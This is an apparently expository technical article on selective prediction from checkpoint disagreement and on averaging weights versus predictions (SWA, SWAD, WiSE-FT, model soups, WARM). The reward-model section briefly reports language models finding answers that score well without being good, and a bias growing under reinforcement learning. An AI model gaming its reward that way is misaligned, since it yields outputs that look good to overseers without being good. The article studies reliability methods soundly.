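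The method is called Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues introduced an early version in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2022), and Rabanser, Thudi and six colleagues published the current version in February 2025. Stephan Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), describes the experiments in full.

### Scoring disagreement

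Suppose a run saved $T$ checkpoints, the last of which is the final one. Let $a_t(x)$ be 1 if checkpoint $t$ gives input $x$ a different label from the final checkpoint, and 0 if the labels match. The score is

$$g(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Bigl(\frac{t}{T}\Bigr)^{k} a_t(x).$$

The model answers if the score is at or below a threshold and defers otherwise. The constant $k$ sets how much more a late disagreement counts than an early one, and with $k = 0$ all disagreements count equally.

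Take two images, ten checkpoints and $k = 2$. The final checkpoint labels both images "7".

| | Labels from checkpoints 1 to 10 | Disagreements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1, 7, 1, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 1 and 3 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 |
| Image B | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, 7, 1, 7 | 7 and 9 | 0.49 + 0.81 = 1.30 |

Each image has two disagreements, so a plain count could not distinguish them. With a threshold of 0.5, the model answers "7" for image A and defers on image B.

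Early disagreement means little because a barely trained network gets most things wrong, including inputs it will soon learn to classify easily. Late disagreement is rarer. Suppose that 60% of the training examples have a different label at the first checkpoint than in the final model, but only 1% do at the ninth. An input that changes its label after the ninth checkpoint is then very unlike the examples the model has learned. Rabanser and colleagues formalized this argument with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average. They also tested it on images, and found that disagreement fell quickly towards zero for test images that the final model classified correctly but stayed much higher for those it got wrong.

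A toy example in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* shows that the final checkpoint can be confident about points on which earlier checkpoints disagreed. Rabanser trained a linear classifier to separate two clouds of points, then moved the clouds closer together until they overlapped. The final classifier was still confident everywhere except in a narrow strip between the classes. But its boundary had shifted repeatedly during training, and the disagreement score marked a much wider region as uncertain.

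The exact weighting isn't critical. Values of $k$ between 1 and 3 generally worked best, and much higher values reduced accuracy at medium coverage. Rabanser also tried scoring only the last disagreement, but the timing of that disagreement varied too much from run to run, and the weighted sum did better. The method also extends to predicting numbers, where $a_t$ becomes the distance between checkpoint $t$'s prediction and the final one.

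### Results on familiar data

For the main experiments, Rabanser trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food101 (photographs of dishes) and StanfordCars (photographs of cars). The runs lasted 200 epochs, or 400 for StanfordCars, and saved a checkpoint every 50 updates. The deep ensemble combined ten separately trained networks. The table gives accuracy in percent on the inputs each method answered. "Both" means computing the disagreement score within each of the ten runs and averaging the ten scores.

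| Dataset | Coverage | Final checkpoint's confidence | Disagreement | Deep ensemble | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 96.4 | 96.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 98.1 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 78.2 | 80.4 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 82.1 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| Food101 | 90% | 85.3 | 85.7 | 86.2 | 86.7 |
| Food101 | 80% | 87.1 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 91.3 |
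| StanfordCars | 90% | 83.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| StanfordCars | 80% | 87.6 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 89.7 |

Ranking inputs by disagreement gave higher accuracy than ranking them by confidence in every row, by 0.1 to 2.8 points. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so a model that answers 80% of them would make about 1,430 mistakes if it ranked them by confidence and about 1,230 if it ranked them by disagreement. The deep ensemble was slightly more accurate than disagreement in six of the eight rows. Combining the two added at most a point to the deep ensemble's accuracy, and with 25 checkpoints from each of ten runs, it would take 250 forward passes per input.

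Rabanser stopped training early where necessary so that every method had the same accuracy at full coverage (75.1% on CIFAR-100, for example). This is a fair way to compare how well the methods rank their answers, but it removes the extra accuracy that a deep ensemble normally has and would keep in deployment.

A separate set of results gives the AUROC for each method's ranking. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.865 for confidence, 0.872 for disagreement and 0.880 for the deep ensemble. On SVHN, where both the training and test images were house numbers, disagreement had the highest AUROC at 0.932, compared with 0.912 for the deep ensemble and 0.895 for confidence.

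The thesis also includes CIFAR-100 results for a larger network, ResNet-50, but these are hard to treat as independent confirmation. All five methods in the table score exactly 1.0 point higher than with ResNet-18 at 90%, 80% and 70% coverage, and exactly 0.5 points higher at 60% and 50%. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, and the thesis doesn't explain it.

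Checkpoints have a clearer advantage when training must protect private data. Differentially private training adds noise so that no single example has much influence on the model, and each extra run on the same data uses more of a fixed privacy budget. The members of a deep ensemble therefore need more noise than a single model would, while extra checkpoints from one run use no more of the budget. Under the strictest privacy setting on SVHN, Rabanser measured how many inputs a private model could answer while matching the accuracy of a non-private one. It could answer 59% using disagreement between checkpoints, 49% using confidence and 22% using a deep ensemble of five.

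### How many checkpoints it takes

The main experiments used between 800 and 2,200 checkpoints per run, more than most people would run on every input. In both the 2022 version and the thesis, 25 to 50 checkpoints were competitive, and hundreds more brought only small improvements, mainly at low coverage. Rabanser found that ten were enough for a system that defers on no more than 30% to 50% of its inputs. Measuring disagreement among ten checkpoints takes as many forward passes as a ten-member deep ensemble, but one training run instead of ten.

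Ties probably explain why the method needs more checkpoints at low coverage. An input scores zero if, say, nine earlier checkpoints all agree with the final one, and many inputs may score zero. If 60% of them do, the method has no basis for choosing the safest 30%. Using more checkpoints makes it more likely that a brief disagreement will be detected, which breaks some of the ties.

### Consistent errors under shift

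The thesis's closest test of the method on shifted data is an outlier detection experiment. Rabanser showed images of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the disagreement score helped separate these images from ordinary test images. Rabanser describes the results as preliminary. House numbers belong to none of the CIFAR classes, so every prediction on them is wrong, and the experiment tests only whether the score can detect unfamiliar inputs. Under distribution shift, unfamiliar inputs still have right answers, and the score has to separate the model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

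Rabanser and Papernot measured abstention under shift, using artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images and tissue slides from a new hospital, but they ranked answers by the final model's confidence. They calculated the area between each model's accuracy-coverage curve and the best curve possible for a model of the same overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this area grew from 0.004 for clean images to 0.106 for the most heavily damaged ones. Some of this growth comes from lower accuracy alone, because a less accurate model has more mistakes to rank wrongly. They concluded that models become confidently wrong under shift and that abstention then needs additional safeguards.

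It is an open question whether disagreement between checkpoints would do better. A network trained on handwriting might classify a 7 with a very short top stroke in a house number as "1" at every checkpoint. The image's disagreement score would then be zero, the lowest possible, so the model would answer "1" at any threshold that lets it answer any inputs.

Errors like this also occur on familiar data. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that a model can settle on the wrong label for an input, and can be right about an input whose label never settles. The method works on familiar data because the labels a model learns early and keeps are usually correct there, but this is much less certain after a shift. A feature that reliably identified a class in the training data may be associated with a different class in the target data, and the model can rely on that feature throughout training.

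A deep ensemble trained from different random weights is more likely to expose such errors, because its members usually end up in different loss basins and are less likely to rely on the same misleading feature. A local deep ensemble should have less of this advantage.

On the other hand, models tend to disagree more on shifted inputs, so the disagreement score might still catch many errors. But Abe and colleagues found that the extra disagreement comes mostly from inputs on which each model is already unsure. If that holds here, the final checkpoint's confidence alone would catch some of those errors.

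Distribution shift also makes the threshold harder to set. Rabanser chose thresholds on one half of the test images and applied them to the other half, with almost no change in performance. That works when both halves come from the same source. On shifted data, a threshold meant to give 80% coverage could lead the model to answer far more or far fewer than 80% of inputs, even if the ranking remained good.

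It is also uncertain how well the method suits fine-tuning. The main experiments trained networks for hundreds of epochs, but a fine-tuning run may make only three passes through its data, with most predicted labels settling during the first. Rabanser warns that the signal weakens when a run converges on nearly identical solutions. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, go further and describe single-run ensembles, including those built from checkpoints, as typically incompatible with fine-tuning. That seems too strong, because averaging three LoRA checkpoints improved calibration in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The language models that Li and colleagues studied also gave different answers to the same maths problems at different checkpoints, so the method would have some disagreement to measure.

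### Disagreement or averaged probability?

Another way to decide when to abstain is to use a checkpoint ensemble's averaged probability as the confidence score, as ASPEST does. Both methods require storing the checkpoints and running them on each new input, but they treat the answer differently.

In the house-number example from the first section, three checkpoints give the correct label, "7", probabilities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.05, and the last of them, the final checkpoint, answers "1". Both earlier checkpoints disagree with it, so the disagreement score is at its maximum and the model defers. Averaging changes the answer to "7", with a confidence of 0.52. If the threshold is 0.5, the ensemble answers correctly without human review.

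Using checkpoint disagreement to decide when to abstain doesn't change the final checkpoint's answers, so accuracy at full coverage always equals the final checkpoint's. Averaging in a few poor checkpoints, however, can turn right answers into wrong ones. This matters to anyone who has already tested the final model thoroughly and doesn't want its answers to change.

Averaging the checkpoints' probabilities preserves information that a disagreement score loses. If every checkpoint answers "7" with a probability of about 0.4, the disagreement score is zero, just as it would be if they were all 99% sure. The averaged probability would be about 0.4 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. It can also be used directly as a confidence estimate, though not necessarily a well-calibrated one, whereas a disagreement score has to be calibrated before it can be read as a probability.

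A hybrid could keep the final checkpoint's answer but take its confidence from the average, which in the example gives "1" a probability of only 0.48. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a large fine-tuned image classifier and a much smaller one, rather than with checkpoints. The pair's weighted average almost always separated right answers from wrong ones better than the large model's confidence did. Because the hybrid kept the large model's answers, it showed that the improvement didn't come only from better answers. Their test sets included photographs from shifted distributions, so the idea seems worth trying with checkpoints.

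Disagreement can also save some computation. Its terms are never negative, so a program can run the latest checkpoints first and defer as soon as the total passes the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the program can defer on image B after running only the final checkpoint and the ninth. For image A, it can stop after six checkpoints because the four earliest could add at most 0.30, too little to pass the threshold.

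The thesis does not compare disagreement between checkpoints with the averaged probability of the same checkpoints. That comparison would need only the saved checkpoints and a labelled test set. Using a shifted test set would show which score better detects errors that persist through training.

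## Is it better to average the weights instead of the predictions?

Averaging the weights is usually better for accuracy, but it is a poor substitute for averaging predictions when the goal is calibration. If the models share a loss basin, averaging their weights produces one model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them. In tests on image classifiers, this was about as accurate under shift as averaging predictions, or slightly more accurate. Wortsman and colleagues found that prediction ensembles improved calibration and weight averages did not. An averaged model also has no members whose disagreement could show that an input is difficult.

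### Why the average of two good models can be useless

Suppose a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units computes $\max(0, w_1x) + \max(0, w_2x)$. It computes $|x|$ with weights (1, −1) and also with weights (−1, 1), which swap the roles of the two units. Averaging these weights gives (0, 0), so the network outputs zero for every input, whereas averaging the outputs gives $|x|$.

Large networks can fail just as badly. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, review earlier experiments in which the average of two networks trained from random weights was no more accurate than guessing. The average worked if the networks had shared the first part of their training, or if both had been fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. Researchers call two models $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ linearly connected if accuracy doesn't dip on the straight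 line between them:

$$\text{acc}\bigl((1-\alpha)\theta_A + \alpha\theta_B\bigr) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\text{acc}(\theta_A) + \alpha\,\text{acc}(\theta_B) \quad \text{for all } 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Checkpoints from one fine-tuning run share their pre-training and some of their fine-tuning, so they often meet this condition, but a shared starting point does not guarantee it. In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large, an older language model, 32 times to recognise paraphrases, with learning rates that varied by a factor of up to a thousand. The best model scored 88.8, and the model made by averaging the weights of all 32 scored 15.8.

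### The first-order argument

If the checkpoints are close together, averaging their weights gives nearly the same predictions as averaging their outputs. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, showed this with a Taylor expansion. Let $f(\theta)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to some label, and let $\Delta_k = \theta_k - \bar\theta$ be checkpoint $k$'s distance from the average. Then

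$$f(\theta_k) = f(\bar\theta) + \nabla f(\bar\theta)\cdot\Delta_k + O(\|\Delta_k\|^2).$$

The $\Delta_k$ sum to zero, so the middle term disappears when we average over the checkpoints:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(\theta_k) = f(\bar\theta) + O(\Delta^2),$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest of the distances. The checkpoints differ from one another by an amount proportional to $\Delta$, but the two kinds of average differ only by an amount proportional to $\Delta^2$.

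For example, suppose a model has one weight $w$ and gives the correct label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-w})$. Checkpoints with $w = 1.0$ and $w = 1.4$ predict 0.731 and 0.802, which average 0.767, while the averaged weight, 1.2, predicts 0.769. If the checkpoints are twice as far apart, at 0.8 and 1.6, their predictions average 0.761 and the averaged weight still predicts 0.769, so the gap between the two methods is about four times as large. In both cases the weight average is more confident than the prediction average. The approximation misses this difference because it ignores second-order terms.

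Izmailov and colleagues tested how closely a weight average approximates a prediction ensemble on CIFAR-100, using checkpoints from short learning-rate cycles. The weight average and the ensemble gave the same label to 95.26% of test images, while consecutive checkpoints agreed on at most 87.33%. The probabilities matched less well, so a weight average can reproduce most of an ensemble's labels without reproducing its confidence. The average distance between the weight average's probabilities and the ensemble's was 0.079, compared with 0.126 for consecutive checkpoints.

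### SWA: averaging late checkpoints

The method in that 2018 paper is called stochastic weight averaging (SWA). After about three-quarters of a normal training run, SWA keeps the learning rate fairly high or starts to cycle it, and adds the current weights to a running average at the end of each epoch or cycle. After averaging, networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the training data, need one more pass over that data to recompute the statistics.

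On CIFAR-100, SWA raised the accuracy of a 164-layer residual network from 78.49% to 79.77%, while a prediction ensemble with the same training budget reached 79.84%. For a wide residual network, accuracy was 80.82% with ordinary training, 81.46% with SWA and 82.27% with the ensemble, so SWA achieved less than half of the ensemble's gain.

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints can produce a much better network than any of them. When Izmailov and colleagues trained the wide network at a constant learning rate, the individual checkpoints were about 65% accurate, while the network with their averaged weights was 81.7% accurate. The high learning rate kept the weights moving around a good solution, and averaging cancelled much of that movement.

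Lowering the learning rate has a similar effect, as some algebra shows. Let $u_k = \theta_k - \theta_{k-1}$ be the total change in the weights between two saved checkpoints. The average of $K$ checkpoints is

$$\bar\theta = \theta_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{K} \frac{K-k+1}{K}\,u_k.$$

Averaging the weights of four checkpoints shrinks the three changes between them to 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 of their actual size, as if the learning rate had been falling. The match isn't exact, because smaller steps would have changed the later gradients. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) also suggests that averaging can act as a proxy for learning-rate decay. Averaging the last few checkpoints should therefore help less if the fine-tuning run already ends with a low learning rate.

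### SWAD: choosing the window

In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) adapted SWA to domain generalisation, where a model has to work on a kind of data it did not see in training. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pre-trained ResNet-50s on all but one of a dataset's domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and tested them on the one left out.

SWAD averages the weights after every update instead of once per epoch. Averaging starts when the validation loss on source data first stops improving, and ends once that loss has stayed 20% or 30% above its value when averaging began. This leaves out the undertrained weights at the beginning of the run and the most overfitted ones at the end.

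The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of both methods and ordinary training on PACS, a small dataset with four domains, and on ImageNet and its artistic renditions (ImageNet-R).

| | PACS, source | PACS, unseen domain | ImageNet, source | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.6 | 85.3 | 76.5 | 36.7 |
| SWA | 97.1 | 85.9 | 76.9 | 37.5 |
| SWAD | 97.7 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 38.8 |

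Choosing the window mattered more than averaging every update. SWAD's accuracy on unseen domains averaged 83.0% across PACS and VLCS, another collection of photographs. It fell to 82.2% when Cha and colleagues averaged the weights from only every hundredth update, and to 81.7% when they used a fixed window late in the run. Averaging late weights does not always help under shift. On VLCS, SWA with a fixed window scored 76.6%, while ordinary training scored 77.5%.

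SWAD's accuracy on unseen domains averaged 66.9% across five datasets, which Cha and colleagues describe as a gain of 3.6 points over the published baseline. That comparison slightly favors SWAD, because on the largest dataset they trained for three times as many updates as the baseline had. When they retrained the baseline, its average rose from 63.3% to 64.2%, reducing the gain to 2.7 points.

The SWAD paper attributes the gain to flatness. If a shift in the data moves the loss surface, a model in the middle of a wide, flat region should lose less accuracy than one near the edge. But sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for flat regions directly, scored only 85.5% on PACS's unseen domains. SWAD did find flatter solutions than that method, so flatness may still explain the gain, but averaging could also help by reducing noise in the weights.

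### WiSE-FT: going halfway back

WiSE-FT averages the model from the end of fine-tuning with the pre-trained model it started from:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre-trained}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

Averaging the weights of the first and last checkpoints of one run requires a pre-trained model that can already do the task to some extent. CLIP can, because it classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted sets, including ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that an older network had misclassified.

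| | ImageNet, source | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained CLIP | 76.6 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 86.2 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Equal average of the two | 86.8 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised source accuracy by almost ten points but lowered accuracy under shift by almost five. The equal average was more accurate than either model on both source and shifted data. Its gain under shift is the largest from any kind of averaging described so far. Choosing $\alpha$ by the shifted test scores would have added only half a point, so the equal average did nearly as well as the best $\alpha$ without using target labels.

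WiSE-FT also reduces the risk of choosing the wrong training settings. Models trained with two different learning rates could score within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet but differ by as much as eight points under shift, a gap that could not be detected from source validation data. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging did better than changing the learning rate, stopping earlier or penalising distance from the pre-trained weights.

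In one experiment, only the model's final layer was fine-tuned. The model's scores are linear in that layer's weights, so averaging the weights is exactly the same as averaging the scores. An equal average of the pre-trained and final-layer models raised accuracy under shift from 72.6% to 75.9%, but lowered source accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%. An ensemble of the two models' scores would have given identical answers, so the improvement under shift can't be specific to weight averaging. The two models made different mistakes, and the pre-trained model was more confident on most of the shifted sets.

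### Model soups: averaging separate runs

In the main experiment of *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times with randomly chosen settings and averaged the weights into "soups". A "greedy" soup starts with the model that has the best validation accuracy and tries adding the others in order, keeping each one only if the average's validation accuracy doesn't fall. The greedy soup kept five of the 72 models. The experiment used the same five shifted sets as WiSE-FT.

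| | ImageNet, source | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Average weights, all models | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Average predictions, all models | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Average weights, greedy selection | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Average predictions, greedy selection | 81.90 | 49.44 |

Averaging weights was more accurate than averaging predictions under shift, but less accurate on source data. The two methods differed by at most about 1.3 points, much less than either one gained over the best single model on shifted data. Greedy selection improved accuracy on source data but slightly reduced it under shift, probably because it used source images to choose the models. The single-model baseline's accuracy under shift was also partly luck, since the second-best model was only half a point behind on ImageNet but scored only 43.87% under shift.

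Much smaller soups showed the same pattern. With three models that differed only in how strongly their training images were distorted, the soup scored 47.97% under shift, the ensemble 46.33% and the individual models under 44%. At a third of the learning rate, the soup's lead over the ensemble shrank from 1.64 points to 0.39. That fits the first-order argument, because a lower learning rate keeps the models closer together.

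Wortsman and colleagues also worked out when a soup should beat an ensemble. For an equal average of two models, the difference in their losses is approximately

$$L_{\text{soup}} - L_{\text{ens}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{8}\left(-\frac{d^2 L_{\text{soup}}}{d\alpha^2} + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\Delta f)\bigr]\right).$$

The first term measures the curvature of the loss along the line between the two models. If the loss is bowl-shaped there, this term is negative and favours the soup. In the second term, $\Delta f$ is the difference between the models' logits, $\beta$ is a temperature correction, and the variance is over labels drawn from the soup's predictions. This term always favours the ensemble, but it is small when the models are similar or the soup is confident. The formula predicted the measured differences well, except at the highest learning rate.

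It is less clear why a soup does better under shift. One possible reason is that averaging brings the model back towards its pre-trained weights, as WiSE-FT does. If five runs each move the same distance from those weights in perpendicular directions, their average is $1/\sqrt5$, or about 45%, as far away. But this can't fully explain the improvement, because the soups were more accurate than any WiSE-FT average of an individual run.

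Soups require several training runs, so they are an alternative to deep ensembles more than to checkpoint ensembles. SWAD and WiSE-FT are the relevant evidence for someone with only one run. StarSSE falls in between because it uses several short runs that branch from one fine-tuned model. Its weight average also beat the corresponding prediction ensemble on corrupted images.

### Calibration favours averaging predictions

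Wortsman and colleagues compared calibration by fine-tuning 20 CLIP models with identical settings and different random seeds. Averaging the weights and averaging the predictions both improved accuracy, but only averaging the predictions improved ECE. They report these results only as curves, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

The result reflects how far apart the models were. Their ensemble averaged logits, so if the logits had been linear in the weights, the soup would have given exactly the same probabilities and ECE. The difference must therefore come from higher-order terms. Late checkpoints from one run are usually closer together than models from separate runs, so the two methods should give more similar confidence for them. In that case, the weight average loses little compared with the prediction ensemble, but only because the ensemble itself provides little benefit.

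A weight average can also be badly overconfident. Onal and colleagues found this in their experiments with the average at the centre of SWAG's distribution. Temperature scaling could reduce the overconfidence, but it wouldn't show which inputs the checkpoints disagreed on.

### Language models pay for every token

A classifier makes one prediction per input, but a language model makes one for every token it writes. For a 1,000-token answer, averaging the next-token probabilities of five checkpoints takes 5,000 forward passes, while averaging their weights into one model takes 1,000.

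Averaging next-token probabilities also differs from averaging the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose two models write two-letter answers, and one always writes "AA" while the other always writes "BB". Averaging over whole answers gives each of these a probability of one half. If one model always predicts "A" as the next token and the other always predicts "B", averaging at each token also gives "AB" and "BA" a probability of one quarter each, though neither model would write them. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) found that ensembles were more accurate than the best individual model, but that methods favouring answers the models agree on did better than averaging token probabilities. It combined different prompts and model families, so these gains may not carry over to checkpoints of one run.

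In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) applied a version of WiSE-FT to reasoning. They fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on 30,000 maths problems for ten epochs. The chance that a single sampled solution was right (Pass@1) kept rising during training, but the chance that at least one of several was right (Pass@k) peaked early and then fell because the models increasingly repeated the same solution.

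Averaging the final weights equally with those from the end of the first epoch recovered almost all of the lost Pass@k and gave a higher Pass@1 than the final checkpoint. On the MATH500 benchmark, the averaged model did 5–7% better than the final Gemma checkpoint when a majority vote or a reward model chose among many sampled answers. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching a higher Pass@1 with less data than either the final checkpoint or an early one.

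Dang and colleagues explain the result with an upper limit on Pass@k. If $\rho$ is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, then averaged over problems

$$\text{Pass@}k \;\le\; 1 - \Bigl(\bigl(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\rho)\Bigr)^{k/2}.$$

A model that solves each problem half the time has a Pass@4 of 94%. One that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has the same Pass@1 but a Pass@4 of only 50%. Averaging the weights and sampling at a higher temperature both made success more even across problems, but averaging raised Pass@1 while the higher temperature lowered it.

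Temporal sampling, which draws answers from several checkpoints in turn, is also meant to recover the lost variety, but it requires keeping all the checkpoints, while weight averaging keeps only one model. Most of the tests used problems similar to the training data. The exception was a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on general maths, science and coding questions and tested on AIME 2024. Averaging two checkpoints again improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this is weak evidence about distribution shift.

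### Merging checkpoints in large training runs

Developers of large language models now merge checkpoints during pre-training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that merging recent checkpoints improved benchmark scores by two to four points while the learning rate was constant. This advantage mostly disappeared as the learning rate fell over the final 5 trillion of 25 trillion training tokens. The reported gain may be slightly inflated, because the developers tried three merging windows at each point and kept the best.

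Results from other developers are mixed. The released base model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, spaced 25 updates apart, and was stronger than any of the six. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports averaging windows of 12 to 16 late checkpoints. The gains were small and on German, and the developers did not consider averaging a decisive source of capability.

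These results come from pre-training and were not measured under distribution shift, so they are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. They do suggest that averaging the last few checkpoints helps little once the learning rate has fully decayed. Dang and colleagues averaged checkpoints from the beginning and end of fine-tuning, which combines two different behaviours instead of smoothing out noise.

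### Reward models: WARM

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score higher. This training creates distribution shift for the reward model, because the answers become less like those it learned from. The language model may also find answers that score well without being good. Ramé and colleagues introduced WARM (weight averaged reward models) in 2024 to make the scores more reliable. WARM fine-tunes several reward models from the same starting weights with different settings, then averages their weights. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tests WARM with six models as a baseline, following the original recommendation.

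WARM did not prevent the problem when *Alignment Tampering* (2026) later used it in reinforcement learning that tended to amplify a bias in the language model. The bias grew with all three reward-modelling methods tested, and it grew fastest with WARM. All three gave biased answers higher rewards than unbiased ones, and averaging cannot remove an error that every averaged model makes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about prediction ensembles, since reward models that come from the same base model may make correlated errors.

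A prediction ensemble at least lets the trainer be more cautious when the models disagree. If five reward models score an answer 9, 9, 8, 9 and 2, the trainer can use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for the spread. WARM averages the models' weights into a single model that gives one score, so the trainer can't tell that one of the original models would have scored the answer 2.

### Which average for which purpose

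Weight averaging is the better first choice for improving accuracy with a single forward pass. It is also easy to check. If the models lie in different basins, their average will usually do badly even on source data, so a held-out source set can reveal the failure without target labels. But a good source score doesn't guarantee an improvement under shift, as SWA's result on VLCS shows.

Averaging predictions makes more sense when confidence determines what happens next, such as whether a person reviews the case. The extra forward passes help only if the checkpoints disagree enough to change the confidence scores. A system could also answer with the weight-averaged model and run the separate checkpoints only on inputs where that model's confidence is close to the threshold. This would save most of the computation, but it would miss the mistakes that the averaged model makes with high confidence.
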